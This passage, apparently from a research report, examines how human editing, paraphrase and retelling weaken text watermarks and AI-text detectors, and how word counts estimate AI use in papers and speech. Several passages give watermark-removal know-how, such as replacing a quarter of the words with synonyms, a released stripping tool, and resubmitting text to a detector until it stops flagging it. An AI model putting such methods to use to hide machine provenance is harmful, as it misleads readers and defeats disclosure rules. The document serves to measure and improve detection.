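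People removed more of the statistical signature than machine paraphrasers did. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that every kind of paraphrase they compared became detectable within 400 to 800 tokens, and that human rewrites took the most text to detect. This ranking is approximate because the machine paraphrasers worked on different texts, which a different model had generated.

### How far the result carries over

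The watermark in this experiment was probably stronger than a provider would choose. Setting δ = 4 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 55, and readers in a separate comparison preferred the unwatermarked answer 109 times out of 177. If the original surplus had been half as large and the students had kept the same fraction of it, a detector would have needed four times as much text, about 3,200 tokens.

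The students' goal had the opposite effect, because it gave them a reason to reword every sentence, even those that someone using a chatbot's answer in a report would leave alone. Ordinary editing should therefore leave more of a watermark than they did. The study cannot show how much more, because it covers at most 60 short passages from one 2023 model, with one type of watermark and one student per passage. It is good evidence that determined people find it hard to erase a strong watermark completely while looking at the original, but the 800-token figure could be quite different for another model or group of writers.

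### Editing to improve the text

Most people who edit AI text want to improve it. *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) tested how such editing affects stylometric detectors. Ten open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters answered prompts for creative writing, rewriting, summaries and factual questions. Then 25 editors, all native English speakers experienced in correcting AI text, checked facts, removed errors and improved the style. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o also edited the original answers, using three prompts, one of which asked for more natural prose.

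The collection contains 2,187 expert-edited texts. Artemova and colleagues give a total of about 6,500 in their summary because they also count the unedited answers and the human-written answers to the same prompts. The table shows how well some of their detectors separated each version from the human-written answers, measured by AUC.

| Detector | Unedited | Edited by experts | Edited by Llama 3.1 | Edited by GPT-4o |
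|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Log probability (with Qwen2-7B) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| MAGE | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| AIGC MPU | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-base detector | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Binoculars and the log-probability detector rely on word predictability, while the others are trained classifiers. Expert editing reduced Binoculars' AUC by 0.23, while model editing reduced it by only 0.04 to 0.06. The difference was much smaller for MAGE, and OpenAI's old detector did no better than guessing after any kind of editing. People therefore seem to remove more of the trace than models do, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the detector. All of these detectors were fairly weak even on unedited text, and Artemova and colleagues did not test commercial ones. Their result agrees with the larger effect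 of human edits on EditLens scores.

The amount of rewriting does not explain the difference. By an automatic comparison, the experts changed 70% of the text on average, GPT-4o 60% and Llama 80%. Llama's versions were easier to detect than the experts' even though Llama changed more. Length does not seem to explain it either, since the model-edited versions were about half as long as the expert-edited ones, which should have made them harder to detect.

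Artemova and colleagues had recommended changing only 20–40% of each answer. Several editors said this limit was hard to keep to because rewriting a whole section could work better than repairing parts of it. *Beemo* did not test watermarks, but this habit could affect how much of a watermark survives editing. If an editor replaced 70% of the tokens at random, a watermark with a one-token window would keep 9% of its signal and one with a four-token window about 0.2%. If the editor instead replaced the same share by rewriting whole sections and leaving the rest alone, either watermark could keep nearly 30%.

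### What professional writers change

Edits by professional writers show more precisely which parts of AI prose people object to. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 people with training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction, averaging 205 words each. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had written the paragraphs under a prompt that already told them to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The writers could mark any stretch of text, rewrite or delete it, and assign the problem to one of seven categories.

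They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of them, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. Purple prose, lack of specific detail and inconsistent tenses made up nearly all the rest. The proportions were similar for all three models, so this kind of editing probably does more to remove the signs of AI writing than to remove the differences between models.

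About three quarters of the edits replaced one wording with another of similar length, while 18% were mainly deletions and 8% mainly insertions. By an automatic measure, 70% of the edits other than deletions kept the meaning, though Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that the measure's cut-off is arbitrary. Most of the edits therefore improved the wording without changing the meaning, and such edits affect the words that carry most of a watermark.

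The editor also affects what survives. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, they averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph and agreed only moderately on which passages needed work. One paragraph described numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer shortened this to "stared back", another replaced it with a new image, and the third deleted it.

Even these editors left many recurring patterns in place. For example, the models used phrases of the form "a mix of pride and …" more often than human authors did, and the editors left 46% of them unchanged, perhaps because no single instance looks suspicious.

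### Making a draft sound like oneself

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary users can replace a model's style with their own. Their 81 participants chose writing tasks in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows, eulogies and letters of apology. They wrote some texts alone. For each of the others, they supplied the details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to reflect their own style.

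Baumler and colleagues measured style with an embedding model trained to give similar numbers to texts by the same author. On the unassisted texts, the model ranked the right author first out of 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

For the tasks in which participants cared most about style, editing raised the drafts' average similarity to the participants' own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered their similarity to other AI drafts from 0.73 to 0.69. The edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participants' own. They also resembled one another more than the unassisted texts did, because different people had left the same features of the drafts unchanged.

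The participants did not notice the difference. They rated their edited texts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. The measurement may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the edited and unassisted texts came from different tasks, and a person may write vows differently from apologies. On the other hand, Baumler and colleagues excluded anyone who never edited a draft, so the results don't cover people who accept what the model wrote.

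The effect of editing varies widely between texts, which averages don't show. In one example from Baumler and colleagues, a participant edited an apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant, switching to British spelling, replacing a few words and adding several remarks of their own. The score from Pangram, the commercial detector, fell from almost certainly AI to almost certainly human. The score did not change for a set of wedding vows that was edited much more lightly.

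The apology also shows that a watermark can respond to editing quite differently from a style detector. About a quarter of the words in the final letter are new, but they are concentrated in a few places, so about half of all the words still follow the same four words as in the draft. If the draft had carried a watermark with a four-token window, it would have kept roughly half its signal, about twice what the dilution formula predicts for the same amount of scattered editing. Machine paraphrase tends to do the reverse, removing much of the watermark while barely affecting commercial style detectors. A single letter cannot establish a rule, but it does show that neither signature is always more durable.

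### What people alter and what they leave

The studies agree reasonably well about which features attract an editor's attention.

| Feature | What people did with it | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | Used them five times as often as the drafts did | Baumler and colleagues |
| Spelling and punctuation | Brought in their own habits, including British spellings and typing errors | Baumler and colleagues |
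| "Dive" and "endeavor" | Removed every instance, though there were fewer than ten of each | Baumler and colleagues |
| Em-dashes | Removed 23% of 254 | Baumler and colleagues |
| "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" | Removed only two of each, out of about 15 to 30 | Baumler and colleagues |
| Clichés and ornate phrases | Professionals often replaced or cut them | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
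| Clichés and ornate phrases | Ordinary users removed some and added others | Baumler and colleagues |
| Complicated passives, repetition and odd openings | Editors named these as things they look for | Artemova and colleagues |
| Facts | Reported correcting them in about 31% of drafts | Baumler and colleagues |
| Core content | Mostly kept it, even in heavily rewritten answers | Artemova and colleagues |

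People seem to change what sounds wrong to them or what they have heard is typical of AI. Few have been warned about "guiding" or "understanding", and neither word stands out in a single sentence. Editing therefore makes AI text harder to recognise for readers who rely on the well-known signs, but a classifier can still use many small differences in frequency. A watermark does not depend on these stylistic habits, so it can survive in text that has been edited to sound human.

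The evidence on structure is weaker. The writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study edited marked passages within a paragraph, so they had little opportunity to reorganise a whole text. The drafts in Baumler and colleagues' study were too short to have much structure. It is therefore unclear from these experiments how often people rearrange a model's argument in a long report.

### Retelling without the text in view

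In all of these experiments, people could see the text they were rewriting. With the text in view, even someone who tries hard to avoid its wording tends to work through it sentence by sentence, keep its order, and reuse names, technical terms and convenient phrases. These reused fragments eventually let the detector catch most of the 14 students.

People who retell a text from memory have to find most of the words themselves, because they usually remember the gist much longer than the exact wording. They also leave things out, change the order and add their own opinions. In the spoken version of the bridge sentence, no two neighbouring words match the model's original, so even for a watermark with a one-token window, a detector has no original word pairs left to test. With a fixed green list, a detector could still test single words, but the words most likely to survive are the ones that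 the topic requires, such as "bridge", and those carry little of the signal.

Memorable phrases are the exception, because a listener may repeat a good joke or slogan word for word, and the model may have had many alternatives when it wrote it. But one phrase is too short to detect. Suppose someone repeats ten green tokens exactly in a retelling of 100 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and the other tokens green only by chance. The surplus is five tokens and the standard deviation is also five, so z is 1. To reach z = 4, the person would have to repeat 40 green tokens exactly, which few people could do without memorizing the passage.

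The stylometric trace should also fade, since the speaker supplies the grammar and most of the vocabulary. The model's choice of content, such as which points and example it used, might remain. Some of that choice survived machine summaries in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Human retelling would probably preserve less of it, because people remember less systematically than a program summarises, and each person forgets different things.

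Many cases fall between editing and retelling. A student may read an answer, close the window and immediately write a paragraph from memory, then reopen the window to check a name. A journalist may work from notes that contain a few exact phrases. Only an experiment can show how much of the original wording people usually keep in such cases.

### The experiment that would settle more

Much recent work on watermarks still uses programs to imitate human editing. *ByteMark* (2026) deleted each word with a probability of 15% or inserted random tokens amounting to 15% of the text. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for four watermarks, including SynthID. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) represents "human edits" by changing 10% or 25% of a text. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but human editors don't insert random words from a model's vocabulary.

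Real collaboration can also leave very short stretches of model text. Kirichenko's review describes an analysis of 1,445 texts that people wrote with a model. In almost half of them, the average stretch by a single author was three sentences or shorter. A detector that searches for long marked passages would find little in those texts.

A more decisive experiment would start with text from a current chatbot, watermarked at the strength its provider uses. Researchers would randomly assign several hundred people to tasks such as correcting the text, paraphrasing it with the original in view, or retelling it from memory. Some would retell it immediately and others a day later. Participants would not learn about the watermark until afterwards, so that they would edit as they normally do.

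A comparison group would write about the same facts after reading a human-written account. Without this group, words that the topic requires could look like traces of the model. The main result would be the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, for both the watermark and a style classifier, at several text lengths. The researchers would also need to record which runs of words and which facts each person kept. That would show whether a signature had faded because people reworded the text or because they left out most of its content.

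## What providers report about watermarks in use

Most providers waited for a law before watermarking text, though they could have done it well before 2026. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act covers systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content", as United Nations University quotes it. Their providers must mark output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect that a machine generated or altered it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with an exception for very short text, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. Models launched earlier get a transition period. Anthropic says the accompanying Code of Practice, which requires providers to use marking methods, has around 190 signatories.

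OpenAI confirmed in August 2024 that it had built a text watermark and gave reasons for holding it back, which The Decoder (2024) summarised. The detector worked well on text with minor changes but poorly on text that had been translated, rewritten by another model, or generated with special characters between the words, which the user then removed. OpenAI called getting round the watermark "trivial". It also worried that watermarking could be unfair to non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English. Its October 2026 announcement still describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations", so the legal duty explains the timing better than any technical breakthrough does.

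In May 2026, a study for the European Commission (2026) assessed ways of marking text for effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. It rated existing techniques as promising, with reservations. Its definition of robustness combines a technique's maturity with its resilience to editing, but a technique can have one without the other. SynthID-Text is among the most mature text watermarks, since Google has run it in Gemini for two years, but its four-token window makes it sensitive to scattered edits.

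### textGrain after synonym replacement

OpenAI has published the most specific figures on editing, for textGrain, the watermark it announced on 5 October 2026 for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. 樊 reports a test on 400-token texts in which the detection rate fell from 92% before editing to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

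These figures can be compared with the dilution formula from the theory of editing. If detection scores follow bell curves, a rate of 92% means that the average passage scored about 3.7 standard deviations above chance, against a threshold of 2.3. Rates of 66% and 17% imply averages of about 2.7 and 1.4. Replacing 10% of the words therefore removed about 27% of the signal, and replacing 25% removed about 63%. The table shows how random replacement should affect a watermark that starts at a 92% detection rate, for different context windows.

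| Context window | Detection rate after replacing 10% | Detection rate after replacing 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed list) | 85% | 68% |
| 1 token | 76% | 41% |
| 2 tokens | 65% | 23% |
| 3 tokens | 55% | 13% |
| 4 tokens | 45% | 7% |
| OpenAI's result for textGrain | 66% | 17% |

OpenAI's results are close to the prediction for a window of two or three tokens. The real window could be shorter, because synonyms tend to replace the words that carry the most signal. Either way, the drop from 92% to 17% could happen without any special weakness in textGrain. The average passage was not far above the threshold, and losing 38% of its signal would cut the detection rate to 50%.

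A person's edits would often damage the watermark less because they tend to be clustered. If someone rewrote the same quarter of the text in four solid blocks, more than 70% of the signal would survive with a window of two or three tokens, and the detection rate would be around 65% instead of 17%. OpenAI's synonym test is a useful measure of scattered changes, but few people edit that way unless they are trying to disguise a text or are using a program to make the edits.

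Longer texts improve detection, though less than the simple formula implies. By that formula, returning to 92% detection after losing 63% of the signal would take a text about seven times as long, or roughly 3,000 tokens. But if bell curves described the psychology passages perfectly, a rate of 80% at 200 tokens would imply 98% at 400, and OpenAI found about 95%. Some passages probably offer so few choices of wording that extra length adds little, so the text would probably need to be longer than 3,000 tokens.

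The same limit is clearer in mathematics. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI described detection there as "substantially lower", without giving a percentage in its text. Rijo adds that the signal mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates a passage, which is consistent with the synonym results. A full paraphrase changes far more than a quarter of the words, so the detection rate on a 400-token passage should usually fall below 17%, close to the 1% that chance alone produces. Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, told 樊 that settings tuned on English text would need recalibrating for Chinese.

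textGrain may also have less in reserve than other watermarks when editing is heavy. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out how much of its signal has to survive for any detector to succeed, using the same kind of model as the earlier analysis of the Gumbel method. There, the best detector succeeded as long as q + 2p < 1, where p reflects how heavily the text has been edited and q how predictable it is, while simple sums needed q + p < 1/2. For textGrain in its basic form, even the best detector needs q + p < 1/2.

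In the earlier example of 10,000 tokens, this raises the share of the signal that must survive from about 6% to about 40%. There is no difference when the model keeps plenty of choice (q = 0). Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss to textGrain's small table of random values. A larger table would make heavily edited text easier to detect. They also built a toy watermark that gives up the same amount of randomness but can still be detected where textGrain cannot. OpenAI's simple detector, which adds up a score for each token, already reaches the limit for the basic form, so a more sophisticated detector would not change that limit.

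### Light edits and complete rewrites of Claude's text

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and has described its durability without giving figures. It says that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely", but that a rewrite that replaces every word will. Almost all real editing falls between these two cases. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase, translation and mixing with other writing among the reasons why text from Claude might carry no detectable mark.

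Anthropic adds that it is debatable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That position is reasonable for a rule about labelling text, but it is less helpful to a reader who wants to know where an argument came from, because a person can replace every word of an answer and keep all of its reasoning.

The watermark also appears in text that people wrote if Claude translated or heavily revised it. Proofreading leaves much less of a mark because only the words Claude chose can carry it, and a handful of corrections may not be enough to detect. Detecting the watermark therefore doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. People often ask chatbots to revise their writing, so this ambiguity probably affects a large share of marked documents.

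Claude's watermark has the wider coverage. The help page lists 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region, and this includes customers who reach the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The American law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that users cannot turn it off. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how varied the model's word choices are.

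OpenAI is introducing the textGrain watermark for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. It is off for everyone else unless a business that builds on OpenAI's models turns it on. Because detectors can't find a watermark that was never added, this gap in coverage could matter more than editing for anyone checking text on the open internet.

### Rates for untouched text

Google's live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses measured quality, and users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. Anthropic notes that a separate study, in which people compared answers side by side, also found no difference in quality. Users in Google's test rated each answer while it was still on the screen, before they had copied it anywhere, so the test could not measure how much of the watermark remains in an email or an essay two days later.

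On 2 December 2026, Mistral published detection rates of 91–95% for its Keyrings watermark and TextOrca detector on unedited model output. Its false positive rate of 0.1% is a much stricter standard than OpenAI's 1%. If detector scores follow bell curves, OpenAI's 95% detection rate for 400-token psychology passages would fall to about 81% at Mistral's false positive rate.

A high detection rate on unedited text still gives limited protection. If scattered synonyms removed the same share of Mistral's signal as of OpenAI's, detection would fall to between 55% and 65% with 10% of the words replaced, and to below 10% with 25% replaced. This extrapolates from one watermark to another, and the two may use different windows, but it shows how little margin remains after the step from 1% to 0.1%, even for a stronger watermark.

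The way a provider runs its model can weaken a watermark before anyone edits the text. To save time, providers can use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the tokens that fit and replaces the first that doesn't. The replacement has to follow a different set of probabilities, so it is hard to give it the same watermark. In *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 200-token answers by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

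| Watermark | Detected, ordinary generation | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain, with OpenAI's own method for speculative decoding | – | 84% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

OpenAI's method recovers most of the loss but accepts about 5% fewer tokens per round, which slows generation. Sander and colleagues configured the other watermarks to keep full speed, which put SynthID-Text at a disadvantage. The 50% figure is therefore not an estimate for Gemini or Claude, whose providers may make a different compromise. But a detection rate measured in ordinary generation can't be applied to a deployed watermark unless the provider also says how it serves the model.

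These comparisons also show the problem with letting providers choose the tests, since each company's own method came out at or near the top. OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for that comparison, according to Rijo. Meta's team found TextSeal2 slightly ahead of textGrain, by a margin well within the statistical error for ordinary generation. Mistral then found Keyrings ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. All three companies could be reporting honestly, because the ranking depends on the model, the length of the text and how much the watermark is allowed to reduce the variety of the text.

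The need to keep answers varied limits all of these designs. Sander and colleagues state that a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average cannot yield more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. A provider could make its watermark more durable by letting the key control more of each choice, but users who asked the same question twice would then get more similar answers. The published detection rates therefore reflect both the quality of the method and a commercial decision about variety, which the provider could change without telling anyone.

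### Who can run the detector

Outsiders could check the providers' claims by editing watermarked text and running the detector on it, but few have access. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to eligible organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, schools and independent researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. By contrast, both companies let anyone check images.

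OpenAI's stated reason for restricting access to the detector is the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Xiang Li gave 樊 another reason. With unlimited access, someone could use the detector to remove the watermark by changing a few words and resubmitting the text until the detector no longer flagged it. This argument supports limiting how often each person can query the detector, but it is a weaker reason to exclude a researcher who wants to measure how 500 human edits affect the result.

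*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) examines a compromise in which the provider splits the watermark between two keys and publishes one. Anyone could then check text with the public key. If someone used it to strip or forge the mark, the provider could still notice with the private key. People can already remove or forge a watermark without a detector, but they have to change more of the text because they can't test whether it worked. The paper concludes that public detection "carries a real but bounded liability". Meta's TextSeal2 supports the two-key arrangement, though the public check is weaker than the full one and so needs longer text.

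Because providers use separate keys, each provider's detector recognises only its own models. A newspaper checking whether any of four providers' models had helped to write an article would therefore need four detectors. If each had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 4% of human articles. The Commission study's requirements of accessibility and interoperability address these problems, but current practice is further from meeting them than from meeting the requirement of effectiveness on long, unaltered text.

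Chinese rules require providers to put a label in the metadata of generated files, as 樊 explains. The label stays in the file however much someone rewrites the text. Pasting the text elsewhere loses the label but keeps a watermark in the wording, which rewriting weakens. Goedecke, a software engineer, describes a third method, a pattern of look-alike characters such as unusual spaces, which would be easier to add than SynthID. Any program that converts these to ordinary characters would remove the pattern.

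### Removal on purpose and by accident

Many critics say deployment is pointless because anyone can remove a text watermark. *OpenAI zavede vodoznaky pro AI text, neprůstřelné však zdaleka nejsou* (Dolejš, 2026), a Czech trade magazine article, calls textGrain relatively easy to get around. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer, Guillaume Meyer, has released a tool that Meyer says removes the watermark from Claude's text. Meyer's stated motive was dislike of how Claude watermarks text. CREATe also describes complaints from small businesses and Reddit users that Anthropic may be going further than the law requires.

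The critics are right that people can easily remove a watermark if they try. According to OpenAI's figures, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms hides most 400-token passages from the detector, and a program can do that in a moment. Someone could also rewrite the text with a model that doesn't add a watermark.

Defenders of watermarks reply that most people never try to evade them. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most AI-generated content. It expected watermarks to work mainly for popular models and to be of limited use in high-stakes settings. Li similarly told 樊 that textGrain is currently useful mainly for catching text that people copy and paste unchanged, and is unlikely to work on carefully rewritten text.

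That is a sound defence of a modest goal, but it leaves out accidental removal. An editor who has never heard of watermarks can erase one by improving the prose. The professional editors in the *Beemo* experiment rewrote most of the text without trying to hide anything, but many of the people who used a chatbot's draft for a wedding vow or an apology kept most of its wording. The case for deployment depends on how common each kind of behaviour is, which the published rates don't show because they all come from test passages.

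Providers are in the best position to find out how well watermarks survive human editing, because they hold the watermark keys and can see what their models write. A provider could look for public web pages that closely resemble answers it has stored, then measure how much the wording had changed and how often its detector still found the watermark. This method would miss the most thoroughly rewritten texts, and searching users' conversations would raise privacy concerns. But even a partial figure would be more informative than another comparison on unedited text.

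Without such a figure, it is also hard to use a watermark to estimate how much text came from a model. Suppose a researcher ran a detector with a false positive rate of 1% on a large collection of 400-token reviews, and it flagged 10% of them. If nobody had edited the AI reviews, OpenAI's detection rate of 92% would imply that about 10% of the collection came from the model. If people had typically changed a tenth of the words, the detection rate of 66% would imply 14%. If they had changed a quarter, the rate of 17% would imply 56%.

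## Traces of AI vocabulary in what people write and say

Researchers can estimate how much AI writing has entered public text by counting words, without a watermark key or a detector. Chatbots use some words far more often than people do. If "delves" suddenly becomes common across a large collection of documents, many of the authors probably had help from a chatbot. Researchers can also count such words in recorded speech to see whether people have started using them themselves.

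### Excess words in biomedical papers

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They took 15.1 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. To predict the share for 2024, they extended the change from 2021 to 2022 by two more years. For example, a word found in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022 was predicted to appear in 13% in 2024. If a word was declining, they used its 2022 share as the prediction, which gives a smaller surplus than extending the decline would.

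In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. If chatbots caused the whole surplus, writers used them for at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts, or about 78,000 out of 1.5 million. The true figure should be higher, because the surplus leaves out AI-assisted abstracts that don't contain "potential" and those that would have contained it anyway.

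A rare word gives only a weak lower bound on chatbot use, even if its frequency rises sharply. "Delves" was 28 times as common as predicted but still appeared in few abstracts. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rarer words gave a surplus of 13.6 percentage points over the predicted share, and a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They estimate that chatbots helped with at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. By the same measure, four Covid-related words had a surplus of 6.9 points in 2021. The Covid words were tied to a subject, but almost all the surplus words of 2024 were stylistic and could fit any subject, so a new research topic is unlikely to explain their rise.

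The same research group has since refined the calculation. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) give the example of "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with a predicted 33%. The surplus is 17 points. But chatbots could add "these" only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so the share of AI-assisted abstracts must be at least

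(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25%

With the best combination of marker words, the estimate for that month rises to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The 89% covers papers in which a chatbot probably wrote or edited some part, possibly only a single paragraph. In random passages of equal length, the estimate is 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

These estimates depend heavily on predicting what people would have written without chatbots. For one set of marker words, Holzwarth and colleagues report that 95% of papers in 2025 contained at least one, and estimate that 68% had AI help. Those figures imply a prediction that about 84% of papers would have contained at least one of the words without chatbots. If authors had picked up some of the words themselves and the true figure was 90%, the estimated share of papers with AI help would fall to 50%. A simulation recovered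 the correct answer to within two percentage points, but it used known human word frequencies, so it did not test whether the prediction was accurate. Surveys offer some independent support. In one from mid-2025, over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing.

### Estimating a share without judging any single text

A second method also uses a sample of known AI text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied it to peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. They measured how often each adjective appeared in sentences from reviews written before ChatGPT, and in sentences from reviews that a model wrote under the same instructions. They then treated the new reviews as a mixture,

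(1 − α)P + αQ

where P describes human sentences, Q describes AI sentences and α is the AI share. Their estimate is the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable.

Word frequencies can reveal AI use across many sentences even when they can't reliably identify who wrote one. As a simplified example, suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 3% of AI sentences, and AI wrote a tenth of all sentences. If a sentence contains the word, there is only a 25% chance that AI wrote it, so accusing its author would usually be a mistake. In 1,000 sentences, the word would appear about 12 times, compared with 10 if humans had written them all, a difference that could easily be chance. In 100,000 sentences, it would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, a surplus of more than six standard deviations. Using hundreds of words makes the estimate more precise.

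A larger sample reduces chance errors but doesn't correct a mistake in the reference texts. If real authors prompt their chatbots differently from the researchers, Q is wrong however large the sample is. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 35% and 18%, and they attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models.

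The estimated share of AI text in peer reviews for four AI conferences ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, extended the method to 1.1 million papers. They estimated that by September 2024, a model had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, compared with 7.7% in mathematics. The computer science estimate was 2.4% for November 2022, when almost nobody had access to ChatGPT, which gives an idea of the method's false positive rate. Having a model proofread human abstracts raised the estimate by only about one point, so the method mostly measures heavier rewriting.

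Other kinds of writing show similar levels. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in late 2024 AI accounted for about 18% of the text in financial consumer complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. Growth had levelled off by then, either because adoption had peaked or because newer models were harder to recognise.

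The evidence from other languages is more mixed. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news articles from 2020–2021 with those from 2023–2024. Words AI favours became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The average change was +15.1%, compared with −4.5% for matched ordinary words. German had one of the largest increases, at 70.8%.

### Speech, where nobody can paste

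A published paper can contain a chatbot's words even if the author hasn't adopted them. In unscripted conversation, speakers have to come up with the words themselves, so speech is a better test of whether people have absorbed a model's word choices.

An early study by Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with over 1,000 conference presentations. Words such as "significant" became more common in both abstracts and talks. But speakers often prepare their words in advance, sometimes from the paper itself, so the talks could be repeating AI-edited text.

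*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) used conversational podcasts about science and technology to avoid this problem. Its researchers listened to a sample episode of each podcast to check that the speech was unscripted. They collected 22 million words, half from before 2022 and half from after, and tracked 34 words whose use had already risen considerably since ChatGPT's release. They found traces of this vocabulary in the conversations too. But comparing two periods can't show exactly when a change began, and a word chosen because it was rising elsewhere might have risen in podcasts for the same unknown reason.

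The largest study, *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), deals with both difficulties. Its data now extend to April 2026. The researchers started with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes, kept those with at least two speakers taking turns, and used a program trained on human ratings to remove speech that sounded scripted, which left 824,634 episodes. To find out which words ChatGPT favours, they had early GPT models polish human texts and measured which words became more common.

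For each of these words, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path for six years before ChatGPT's release. This mix estimates how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT. They excluded from the mix close synonyms and any words that ChatGPT used unusually often or rarely. The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" departed from this estimate.

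| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across all categories | +9% | −35% |
| Sports | −7% | – |

The rise in "delve" was clear in science and technology episodes (95% confidence interval: 22% to 63%) but weaker elsewhere. At its peak, about 100 of every 144 of these episodes with "delve" would have contained the word anyway, so a listener could infer very little about any one speaker from hearing it.

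"Delve" was also an extreme case. Among the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight less common, but only 13 of the rises and two of the falls were statistically credible. Yakura and colleagues report a typical peak for this group of about 50% above the synthetic control, but that is the highest point of each fluctuating curve. The average change in trend they report amounts to only about 11% more use after 18 months.

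### Other explanations for the rise

The filter for scripted speech was about 90% accurate, so some of the remaining episodes may have been scripted. If a tenth were, use of "delve" in them would have had to increase more than fivefold to produce the whole 44% rise. That isn't impossible, since "delves" increased 28-fold in biomedical abstracts. But the rise was almost unchanged when Yakura and colleagues removed the channels that used the word most, so a few hosts reading from AI scripts can't explain it. A host could also have glanced at a chatbot's notes before speaking freely, which no audio filter would detect.

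The synthetic control accounts for words that were already rising steadily, since it has to match each word's path over six years. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all early enough that ChatGPT could not have affected the results. On average, the trend for the most favoured words barely changed at those dates but changed clearly at the real one. They also treated 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT had favoured them, and none departed from its expected path as much as "delve" did.

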